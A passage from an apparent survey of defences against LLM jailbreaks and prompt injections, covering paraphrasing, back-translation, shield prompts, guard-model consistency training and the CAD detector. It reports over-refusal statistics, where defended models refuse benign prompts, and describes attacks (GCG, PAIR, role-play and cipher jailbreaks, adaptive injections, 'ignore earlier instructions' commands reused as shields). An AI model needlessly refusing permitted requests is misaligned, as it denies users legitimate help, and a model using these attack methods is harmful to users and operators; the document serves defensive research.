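The paraphraser can also refuse. When ChatGPT recognised a harmful request, it sometimes returned an apology instead of a paraphrase, and the target model received the apology. Jain and colleagues count this as a second layer of protection, since an attack has to get past two models. But it also means that either model can refuse a benign request that looks harmful. If the paraphraser refuses a nurse's question about a fatal dose, the question never reaches the target model, which might have answered it.

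Even a faithful paraphrase can cause a refusal. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected about 10,000 benign prompts in groups of paraphrases and found that models accept one wording of a request and refuse another. Their test for equal meaning was fairly loose, so some of the paraphrases may also differ in meaning. Still, a defence that rewords every prompt will sometimes cause a model to refuse a benign prompt it would have accepted in the original wording.

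Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it does with gibberish. It flagged about one benign prompt in ten. If those prompts lost as much quality as the average one, the overall loss would fall from 10–15% to 1–1.5%. But many jailbreaks read naturally. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against six jailbreak techniques in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, and it did not lower the success rate at all.

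A gentler alternative keeps the words but splits them into different tokens. On Vicuna, this lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% and the AlpacaEval score from 54.4% to 47.6%. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests with no attack added from 6% to 11%. Models learn to refuse requests that are tokenized in the usual way, so changing the tokens can weaken refusals as well as the attack.

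### Back-translation

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) recovers the hidden request, as GuardT2I does, but from the model's answer. An attacker controls the answer only indirectly, through the prompt, and a harmful answer usually reveals what the attacker wanted.

The target model first drafts an answer without showing it to the user. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, a second language model reads the draft and guesses the request behind it, and the target model responds to this guess. If the target model refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original one too; if not, the user receives the draft unchanged.

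A bad guess can get a benign user refused, and the instructions to the second model make this more likely, because they tell it to choose the most harmful request that fits the draft. Wang and colleagues therefore check how well the guess $S'$ explains the first $N$ tokens of the draft $O$:

$$l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_M(O_i \mid S', O_1, \dots, O_{i-1})$$

Here $P_M$ is the probability the target model gives each token. If $l$ falls below a threshold, the system ignores the guess and returns the draft. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at −2, a typical probability of about 14% per token. The check needs access to these probabilities, so they used it only on open models.

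They measured the loss of answer quality on 80 benign prompts from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. Vicuna's average fell from 6.80 to 6.34 with the check and to 6.11 without it. Since users get either the original answer or a refusal, nearly all of this loss must come from refusals. If a refusal scores 1, the 0.46 drop with the check means that Vicuna refused about six of the 80 prompts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 lost only about 0.1 points each.

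Paraphrasing lowered the average rating by 0.28 points on GPT-3.5, 0.13 on Llama 2 and 0.11 on Vicuna, so neither method always lowers it less. Paraphrasing looks less harmful here than in the tests by Jain and colleagues, perhaps because an average rating changes less than the result of a comparison between two answers.

Back-translation is slower than paraphrasing. An answer to a benign prompt took 42 seconds on Vicuna without a defence, 45 with paraphrasing and 87 with back-translation. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut the back-translation time to 50 seconds.

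### Attacks that depend on wording and attacks that depend on meaning

The AutoDAN and PAIR attacks both produce readable prompts. AutoDAN evolves them with a genetic algorithm, while PAIR has a language model revise the prompt after each reply from the target. The SmoothLLM defence randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and refuses if the model refuses most of the copies.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR, prepared without the defence | PAIR, run against the defence | Benign quality (1–10) |
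|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 96% | 92% | 92% | 6.80 |
| Paraphrasing | 16% | 70% | 20% | 96% | 6.69 |
| SmoothLLM | 8% | 76% | 24% | 98% | 5.89 |
| Back-translation | 2% | 4% | 6% | 44% | 6.34 |

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM stopped most GCG attacks, which rely on an exact string, but most AutoDAN prompts still worked. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the attacker presents a request to plan a theft as a role-playing exercise. The paraphrase replaces nearly every phrase with a synonym but keeps the role and the task, and the model gives the same harmful answer.

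Paraphrasing stopped prepared PAIR prompts surprisingly often for an attack that depends on meaning, so their exact wording must also have mattered. When PAIR had access to the defended model's replies, it produced prompts that still worked after paraphrasing, and the defence gave no protection. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded 46% of the time against paraphrasing and 36% with no defence.

Back-translation held up better because when a reworded request still gets a harmful answer, the second model can recognise the harmful content in that answer. The defence depends on the target model refusing plain harmful requests, and it may fail if the answer is in a cipher. The table's rates come from 50 harmful requests and are lower bounds, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest possible rating for harmfulness.

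An attacker who knows the paraphraser can make it output an adversarial string. Jain and colleagues used an open model as the paraphraser and searched for an input that it would rewrite as a chosen adversarial string. They found one that made the model return all ten tokens of the string. They expect this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

### Learning where to disturb the prompt

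SmoothLLM changes characters at random, which accounts for its low quality score. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a fixed rule that inserts punctuation before, after or around words at certain points in the prompt. A genetic algorithm tries 50 rules at a time, keeps the best and recombines them over 105 generations. It scores each rule by how little the target model complies with 230 harmful training prompts, with a small penalty for added length. The score does not reward good answers to benign prompts, which are protected only by the limit on length. That limit allows a 20-token prompt to gain up to 12 tokens.

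Reš and colleagues tested the rule on 33 open models with 22 kinds of jailbreak and 1,120 benign questions from Quora. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, with high scores for full compliance with harmful prompts and full answers to benign ones.

| Defence | Mean score, harmful prompts | Harmful prompts scoring 8–10 | Mean score, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
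| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

RA-LLM deletes random tokens to see whether the model still complies, and Goal Prioritization adds instructions that rank safety above helpfulness. AlcaTRAz was safer than both and did less harm to benign answers. Llama Guard, a published classifier, seems to have blocked nearly everything, including most Quora questions. This suggests a problem with the set-up, and Reš and colleagues say that the result may depend on their implementation.

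More than a quarter of the attacks still scored 8 or above with AlcaTRAz. The defence worked best against attacks that small changes to the text can break. The median score for one cipher attack fell from 9 to 2, since stray punctuation easily spoils a cipher. The median was still 8 for an attack that uses random search to find an effective string. In rare cases, the model refused a harmful prompt but answered the version with punctuation added.

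Reš and colleagues list several limits. They did not test an attack that adapts to the rule. They also did not compare the rule with random punctuation of the same length, so the benefit of learning it is unproven. The same language model judged the answers in training and in testing, so the search may have exploited that model's biases. The short Quora questions are easy negatives. They did not test hard negatives, long conversations or code, where extra brackets and quotation marks would probably do the most harm.

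### Counter-instructions for agents

Prompt injections, such as those in AgentDojo, plant instructions in the text an agent reads. Attackers often add text that persuades the model to drop its original task. In *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that the defender also wants the model to ignore one instruction and follow another, so they reuse the attacker's persuasive text but put the user's real task after it.

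Let $I$ be the user's instruction, $D$ the retrieved material and $P$ the planted text. Without a defence, the model $M$ gives the attacker's answer. The defender adds a "shield prompt" $S$ and repeats $I$ at the end, hoping for the benign answer:

$$M(I \oplus D \oplus P) = R_{\text{attacker}}, \qquad M(I \oplus D \oplus P \oplus S \oplus I) = R_{\text{benign}}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. Chen and colleagues built four shields from four attacks. One is a command to ignore all earlier instructions. Another uses control characters that imitate deleting the earlier text. A third adds a short invented reply, so that whatever came before looks finished. The most elaborate, the template shield, adds an invented exchange in the model's conversation format. In it, the assistant reports an injection attempt, whether or not there was one, and rejects everything so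 far. The user then confirms the real task.

The table gives results for Llama 3 (8B) against an attack that combines several techniques. "Sandwich" is an older defence that puts a reminder of the task after the material, without a shield. In the direct attacks, the person who supplies the material is the attacker. The last column comes from 2,000 questions with no attack.

| Defence | ASR, retrieved material | ASR, direct attack | Correct answers, no attack |
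|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.00% | 76.92% | 78.05% |
| Sandwich | 21.25% | 49.51% | 80.80% |
| Disregard earlier instructions | 1.35% | 27.40% | 78.55% |
| Imitated deletion | 1.45% | 34.61% | 79.40% |
| Invented reply | 0.10% | 6.25% | 80.75% |
| Template shield | 0.05% | 1.44% | 79.40% |

The shields clearly add protection beyond the reminder. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger attacks made stronger shields, with one exception. The defender also has an advantage because the shield comes after everything the attacker wrote.

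Copying the form of an attack also generalised better than training on examples of it. StruQ, a method that trains the model on injected instructions, let through 27% of the combined attacks when its training data contained only the simplest kind of attack. When the data included one component of the combined attack, that rate was 0.05%, but attacks with an invented reply still succeeded 36% of the time. The shield that tells the model to disregard earlier instructions kept the success rates of both attacks below 1.4%.

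Accuracy on benign prompts rose slightly with every shield. The sandwich defence brought the same gain, so the gain probably comes from repeating the question after a long text. However, the measure checks only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response, so a response that also warned the user about an imaginary injection would count as correct.

Answering questions about a passage is also an easy case for this defence. Harder cases are benign tasks in which the material contains instructions that the user wants the model to follow, such as a request to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. A model that has just been told to distrust everything before the final task may skip those instructions. A shield that cancels all earlier instructions may also cancel the operator's standing rules unless the operator repeats them. Chen and colleagues tested the defence on answering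 questions and classifying film reviews, which involve neither problem.

The shields were weaker when the attacker also used the template technique. Without a defence, direct attacks in the correct conversation format succeeded at least 98% of the time. The template shield lowered the success rate to 1.9% on Llama 3, 8.2% on Qwen2 and 16.8% on Llama 3.1. These attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often. Counter-instructions cannot help against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the user's real task is the harmful one.

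### Added text and hard negatives

Defenders against jailbreaks can add text about safety instead. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with a reminder to answer responsibly. RPO (robust prompt optimization) is closer to GCG because it appends a string optimised by a program, in this case to make the model refuse under attack.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested both defences on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. They measured refusals on ordinary benign prompts (science questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks) and on hard negatives from the XSTest benchmark, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

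| Defence on LLaDA-8B | Average ASR | Ordinary prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |

Both defences appear to do almost no harm on ordinary prompts. On XSTest, however, Self-Reminder raised the refusal rate by 8.34 percentage points and RPO raised it by 16.11, or 15 and 29 additional refusals on the 180 prompts sampled. RPO did better than Self-Reminder on ordinary prompts but worse on XSTest, so a test without hard negatives would have wrongly ranked RPO higher.

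The pattern differed on Dream-7B, another model of the same type. Self-Reminder left its XSTest refusal rate almost unchanged at about 28%, while RPO doubled it to 58%. RPO also made Dream-7B refuse 11.7% of the programming tasks, none of which it had refused before. Hazimeh and colleagues counted only refusals, so these figures do not measure any decline in the quality of the answers.

Mai and colleagues had found larger increases on conventional chat models. They used 500 prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table shows the share that each model refused. ICD adds examples of refusals to the prompt, and PAT adds a string tuned in advance on particular models.

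| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Reminder | PAT | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 12% | 22% | 6% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 15% | 38% | 39% | 36% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 19% | 36% | 76% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 46% | 60% | 76% | 47% | 91% |

Half the prompts came from a category labelled "controversial", which some operators would want a model to refuse. The rates also include answers that opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. Neither point explains the increases, since the prompts and the counting method were the same with and without a defence. Llama 2's rate reached 91% because the model often refused the harmful request in ICD's own example and ignored the user's question.

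Mai and colleagues also gave the models 570 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their headline 29% loss of utility is Llama 2's fall from 31% correct answers to 2% with PAT, which is 29 percentage points, or more than nine-tenths of its correct answers. But they counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so the fall may reflect formatting errors more than lost knowledge. Mistral 7B v0.2 rose from 18% to 50% after a defence that retrained it, mainly because it learnt to answer in the requested format. GPT-4 rose from 77% to between 80% and 82% with the three defences that add text, perhaps because its reasoning became about a third longer.

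## Paraphrase-consistency training: teaching a safety classifier to ignore wording

Paraphrasing every incoming prompt risks making every answer slightly worse. Consistency training instead paraphrases the classifier's training data, so users' requests reach the chat model unchanged. A language model rewords a text many times, and the classifier learns to give all the versions the same verdict.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied paraphrase-consistency training to guard models that score the safety of a chat model's responses. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would block the second sentence, although both are harmless refusals.

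### One score for every wording

Pinneri and Louizos used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered the prompts, paraphrased each answer and then judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning. The guard scored the ones that passed. If $p_i$ is its safety score for the $i$-th of $n$ paraphrases and $\hat{p}$ is the score they should all share, training minimises

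$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert p_i - \hat{p} \rvert$$

The training needs no human labels because $\hat{p}$ comes from the guard's own scores, but nothing in the loss depends on whether $\hat{p}$ is correct. If a guard wrongly passes most versions of a harmful answer, training teaches it to pass the rest. A guard that gives every text the same score has zero loss. Unlike AdvUnlearn, this loss has no retention term to preserve behaviour on benign prompts, so the result depends heavily on how the target is chosen.

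The paraphrases also need to mean the same thing. On a standard test of sentence similarity, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted at its default setting to be close paraphrases. Keeping only its most confident matches raised this to 92%, but found fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. One of the printed test examples pairs a sentence about people returning to "their respective national jurisdictions" with one telling them to "go back to their own country", and a guard may well be right to score these two differently.

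### Choosing the shared score

The simplest targets are the mean and the median of the group's scores. Pinneri and Louizos propose a third, which depends on whether the scores have a long tail on one side. They convert each score to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and compute Bowley's skewness from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$:

$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

If $B$ is clearly positive, a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. If $B$ is clearly negative, a few look much less safe, and the target is a high score, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, around the 40th percentile. The table applies these rules to invented scores.

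| Scores for five paraphrases | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In the first group, the guard classifies three of the five versions as unsafe, but two high scores raise the mean above the cut-off, so training on the mean would teach the guard to pass all five. The skew-aware target keeps the majority's unsafe label. Pinneri and Louizos call their rule conservative, but it isn't in the second group. The two low scores may come from the only wordings in which the guard detected the harm, yet the skew-aware target gives the whole group a safe score, even higher than the median.

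In tests, training on the mean generally reduced inconsistency most, but it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, by 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training on the median lowered accuracy by 0.6% and 1.5%, respectively, while training on the skew-aware target raised it by 2.8% and 2.4%. These are relative changes, so a rise from 80% to 82% counts as 2.5%.

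Pinneri and Louizos explain that the mean pushed scores upwards, so the guards became consistent by calling more responses safe. After training on the mean, some guards no longer gave any response a score below 0.25. The larger guards trained on the median also gave no scores that low, which suggests the same cause. The results for the smaller guards trained on the mean also have no entry for scores above 0.75, so at least one of them may have been giving every response a middling score. That is close to the useless solution that the loss allows.

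### Results for six guards

Pinneri and Louizos measured consistency by the label flip rate (LFR), the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. They tested two sizes each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, using the skew-aware target.

| Guard | Average LFR, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
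| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | +2.83% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | +4.82% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | +2.62% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | −0.16% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | +2.79% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | +2.42% |

The average flip rate fell for every guard, and accuracy rose for five of the six. The sixth, the smaller Granite Guardian, lost about an eighth of a percentage point. Another table in the same paper shows that guard's accuracy rising from 80.1% to 80.5%, so the loss is probably noise.

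### What the average flip rate conceals

If a response counts as flipped when any of its paraphrases changes the label, the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, a response with 15 paraphrases would count as flipped 26% of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of paraphrases therefore can't be compared.

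The averages in the table give equal weight to three groups of responses, however few a group contains, which is a more serious problem. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into these groups by score (below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75), computed a flip rate for each group and averaged the three rates. A response can also change groups when the guard's scores change.

Their own temperature-scaling experiment shows how misleading this can be. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by a constant, which makes a guard more or less confident but never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't create or remove flips. Yet it lowered the larger ShieldGemma's average LFR from 29.8% to 1.1%, only by moving responses between groups.

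Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem. The first two columns of results below use this split for ordinary paraphrases. The last column covers responses with a score of at least 0.75, reworded in styles that were not used in the guards' training: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guard | LFR, labelled unsafe | LFR, labelled safe | LFR, confidently safe, unseen styles |
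|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

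Flips became rarer among responses labelled unsafe, but for five of the six guards they became more common among responses labelled safe. On a service where nearly all responses are safe, the increase could easily outweigh the decrease. If the larger LLaMA Guard labelled 1% of responses unsafe both before and after training, its overall flip rate would rise from 1.1% to 2.1%. The rate would fall only if the guard labelled more than about 10% of responses unsafe.

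Unseen styles caused far more flips. Training reduced these flips for all six guards among confidently unsafe responses, which is a gain because restyling could otherwise get harmful text past a guard. In one example, a response calling for people with mental disabilities to be shut away from society scored 0.26 in plain English and 0.94 in mock Shakespeare. After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.41, so the guard would block both. Among confidently safe responses, however, flips rose for both LLaMA Guards and the larger Granite Guardian, so these guards became more likely to flag some restyled version of a response they had passed.

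It would also help to know how often a guard changes its verdict after an edit that leaves the wording intact. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this for 19 guards that approve or block an agent's actions. They reworded the user's request without changing the action and, as a placebo, altered only the spaces in the request. Compared with the placebo, English paraphrases flipped verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often for general-purpose models and 1.3 to 3.5 points more often for four specialised agent guards. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged, which should have a larger effect, but without a placebo it is unclear how many of their flips come from wording.

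Demirkiran and Ernstberger also found a guard that was consistent because it ignored its input. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all 3,660 paired tests when the researchers withheld the user's request.

### Higher accuracy from stricter guards

A guard can become more accurate overall while blocking more benign responses. Pinneri and Louizos report accuracy and F1 for the guards instead of a false positive rate, but those two figures show which way the errors moved. If F1 treats "safe" as the positive label, as is natural for a guard that outputs a probability of safety, then the benign responses that the guard correctly passes make up this share of the test set:

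$$\text{benign responses passed} = \frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy and $F$ is the F1 score. After training, the larger Granite Guardian correctly blocked more harmful responses (47.2% of the test set, up from 42.2%) but correctly allowed fewer benign ones (36.1% of the test set, down from 39.0%). By the same arithmetic, between 42% and 53% of the test set is benign, so the guard's false positive rate rose by about six or seven percentage points.

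All six guards moved in this direction, blocking 0.5 to 3 more benign responses per 100 tested. If F1 instead treats "unsafe" as the positive label, the guards became more lenient, but that reading fits badly with training targets that mostly lie below the middle of the group.

Greater strictness could explain much of the gain in accuracy. Before training, the larger ShieldGemma passed nearly all benign responses and blocked at most 12% of the harmful ones, so almost any shift towards strictness would have helped it. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain shows a change in what the guards have learnt, because temperature scaling can't change accuracy. But lowering every score a little or raising the cut-off can. A fair comparison would set the original and trained guards to the same false positive rate and count the harmful responses each blocks.

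One of the printed examples shows how training can make the guard stricter across a group of paraphrases. The larger LLaMA Guard originally scored "Don't let anyone in." at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." at 0.90. After training, the scores were closer together, at 0.12 and 0.44, but the guard now blocks the second sentence, which could come from a computer security manual. Whether that is a mistake depends on the prompt, since either sentence could answer a question about immigrants.

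Training also affected calibration, which is how well a guard's confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. The average gap between the two shrank by up to 35% for the LLaMA and ShieldGemma guards. It grew for both Granite Guardians, which had been much better calibrated than the others before training. An operator who had chosen a cut-off other than 0.5 would have to choose it again after training.

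### Consistency against jailbreaks

Pinneri and Louizos trained on natural paraphrases and say they did not address adversarial attacks. Their guards also judge responses instead of prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on attacks on the prompt itself. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak text, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests, and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one.

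They then tried two kinds of training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the refusal it gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activity over the last part of the wrapped prompt resemble its activity for the plain prompt. Both methods take their target from a prompt the model already handles well, which avoids averaging good and bad verdicts.

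The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests with jailbreaks. The benign prompts are all hard negatives, and those from WildJailbreak imitate the style of jailbreaks.

| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | Benign prompts answered, XSTest | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
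| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the benign prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The drop on XSTest is less certain, because that test had only 86 prompts. ACT did less harm on benign prompts but gave much less protection.

The training examples probably explain much of BCT's over-refusal. Every example ended in a refusal, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it saw a wrapper. Consistency also requires answering harmless requests in the same wrapper, but the jailbreak training contained no such examples. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in benign prompts that look harmful would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

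The drop in prompts answered was also smaller on another model, Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced the ClearHarm attack success rate from 76.4% to 11.0% and the share of WildJailbreak prompts the model answered from 97.1% to 89.4%, while its XSTest result did not change. The test attacks included kinds the models had not seen in training, but all of them were static.

### Measuring refusals that depend on wording

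A model should also treat different wordings of a benign request consistently, and its average refusal rate doesn't show whether it does. If a test set contains 20 harmless requests, each in five wordings, a model that refuses all five wordings of one request has the same 5% refusal rate as a model that refuses one wording each of five requests. The first model refuses a topic, perhaps mistakenly, while the second refuses requests because of how they are phrased.

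The refusal study by Anonto and colleagues, which found such contradictions among paraphrases of benign prompts, proposes three measures of them. For each refused prompt $r$, a program finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It gives each accepted prompt $a$ a confusion score:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,U$$

$D$ is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens, $P$ is the average difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens, and $U$ is the difference in perplexity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average over the five neighbours is the prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

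| Model | Prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of the 10,724 prompts (499 and 500), but their Confusion Rates are about 41% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen has a much more coherent boundary between what it accepts and what it refuses. They read Mistral's higher Confusion Depth as a sign that its contradictions are concentrated in certain groups of prompts.

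The gap between the two models depends heavily on the threshold. The nine models in the study have mean indices between 0.670 and 0.754, so a threshold of 0.75 turns small differences into large ones. Anonto and colleagues chose this threshold and the weights by trying combinations. They audited two prompt filters at a threshold of 0.60, and both had a Confusion Rate of 100%, although one refused 97% of the prompts and the other 2.4%.

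The score is also an odd measure of contradiction, because it rises with the differences between the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours. If a model refuses a prompt but accepts a copy with one extra comma, the pair would probably score close to zero, even though this is a very clear contradiction. A model that refuses most prompts, as Llama 2 does, also has fewer accepted neighbours to compare, and the nearest may be about something else. The share of paraphrase groups in which a model both answers and refuses would be easier to interpret.

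Even that simpler measure would depend on the labels. Anonto and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained words such as "can't" or "sorry", which also appear in helpful answers. They kept only prompts that automatic classifiers gave a middling risk score (0.30 to 0.70), so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

Their most useful finding is that the apparent contradictions were more common among refused prompts with low-risk wording. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of a group of paraphrases with riskier wording and 4.2% of a group with low-risk wording close to the original. But high confusion occurred in about 5 of the 18 refusals in the riskier group (28%) and 19 of the 32 in the low-risk group (59%). With so few refusals, the difference is tentative.

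Anonto and colleagues suggest letting a high Confusion Index overturn a filter's refusal. This might help a nurse whose question resembles many that the filter accepts. But attackers also reword harmful prompts to resemble accepted ones, so an attacker who knew of the rule could use it to get a refusal overturned.

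## CAD: a detector trained on an adjustable share of reworded attacks

Teaching a classifier to ignore wording works only if the meaning of a text determines whether it is harmful. For agents, harm often also depends on where the text appears. A request to pay a certain account is harmless in a bill the user asked the agent to pay, but suspicious in a hotel review.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as that review. The user has asked for something harmless and doesn't know the instruction is there, but the agent may follow it and send money or data to the attacker.

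CAD (context-aware detection), which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, checks such material before the agent receives it and deletes the sentences it classifies as malicious. Its training can include reworded attacks, and a number called α sets how much they count. Liu and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks at ten values of α, so their results show how that performance falls as a defender copies the attacker more.

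### Judging a sentence by what it adds

Most earlier filters classify each sentence by itself. CAD also uses the user's request and the rest of the document. A ready-made text encoder $\phi$ turns any text into 1,024 numbers. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the document, and $s_{-j}$ the document without its $j$-th sentence $s_j$, CAD represents that sentence as

$$x_j = \big[\;\phi(s_j),\;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\;\big]$$

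The first half encodes the sentence alone, and the second half is the change that the sentence makes to the encoding of the request and document together. A payment instruction should change the encoding much more for a page of hotel reviews, where nothing else concerns payments, than for a bill. A small neural network turns the 2,048 numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD deletes the sentence if the probability is above 0.5.

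A language model wrote the documents, user requests and attacks in CAD's training data, guided by examples from the banking, Slack (workplace chat) and travel parts of the AgentDojo benchmark. A program inserted each attack between two randomly chosen sentences, which gave 24,665 labelled examples. CAD's results on AgentDojo therefore come from tasks similar to those in its training data.

CAD adds little running time. Agents with it took between 0.91 and 1.05 times as long as agents with no defence. But CAD can only delete whole sentences, so if an attacker puts an instruction in a sentence that the user's task needs, it must either let the instruction through or delete information the task needs.

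### The benchmarks and the adaptive attacker

*MELON* (2025), which presents another injection defence, reports that the full AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Liu and colleagues used the three parts of AgentDojo that their examples came from, which have 57 tasks and 389 attack cases. They also used *AgentDyn* (2026), an extension of AgentDojo with 60 longer tasks and 560 attack cases, set on the code-sharing site GitHub, in online shopping and in daily life.

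AgentDyn's documents contain helpful third-party instructions, which the agent needs in order to finish the user's task. These are hard negatives for an injection filter because, like attacks, they are instructions to the agent. Almost all the defences that looked near-perfect on older benchmarks struggled on AgentDyn.

Both benchmarks come with a fixed attack text, which serves as the static attack. The adaptive attack comes from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its program gives a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of earlier attempts ranked by success rate. The model proposes reasons for the successes and failures and writes a new version, which the program tries on the defended agent. After six rounds, the program keeps the best new version. The attacking model isn't told which defence it faces, and one text has to work for several user requests, since someone who plants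 text on a website can't know who will send an agent there.

Liu and colleagues compared a version of CAD trained without reworded attacks with ten other defences. Sandwich and Spotlighting change the prompt, Progent and DRIFT restrict what the agent may do, and the other six filter the text. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AgentDojo, clean utility | AgentDojo, static ASR | AgentDojo, adaptive ASR | AgentDyn, clean utility | AgentDyn, adaptive ASR |
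|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Sandwich | 59.4% | 44.3% | 36.9% | 53.3% | 33.8% |
| Spotlighting | 58.9% | 52.6% | 46.8% | 36.7% | 34.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| PromptLocate | 60.5% | 43.8% | 21.0% | 48.3% | 33.6% |
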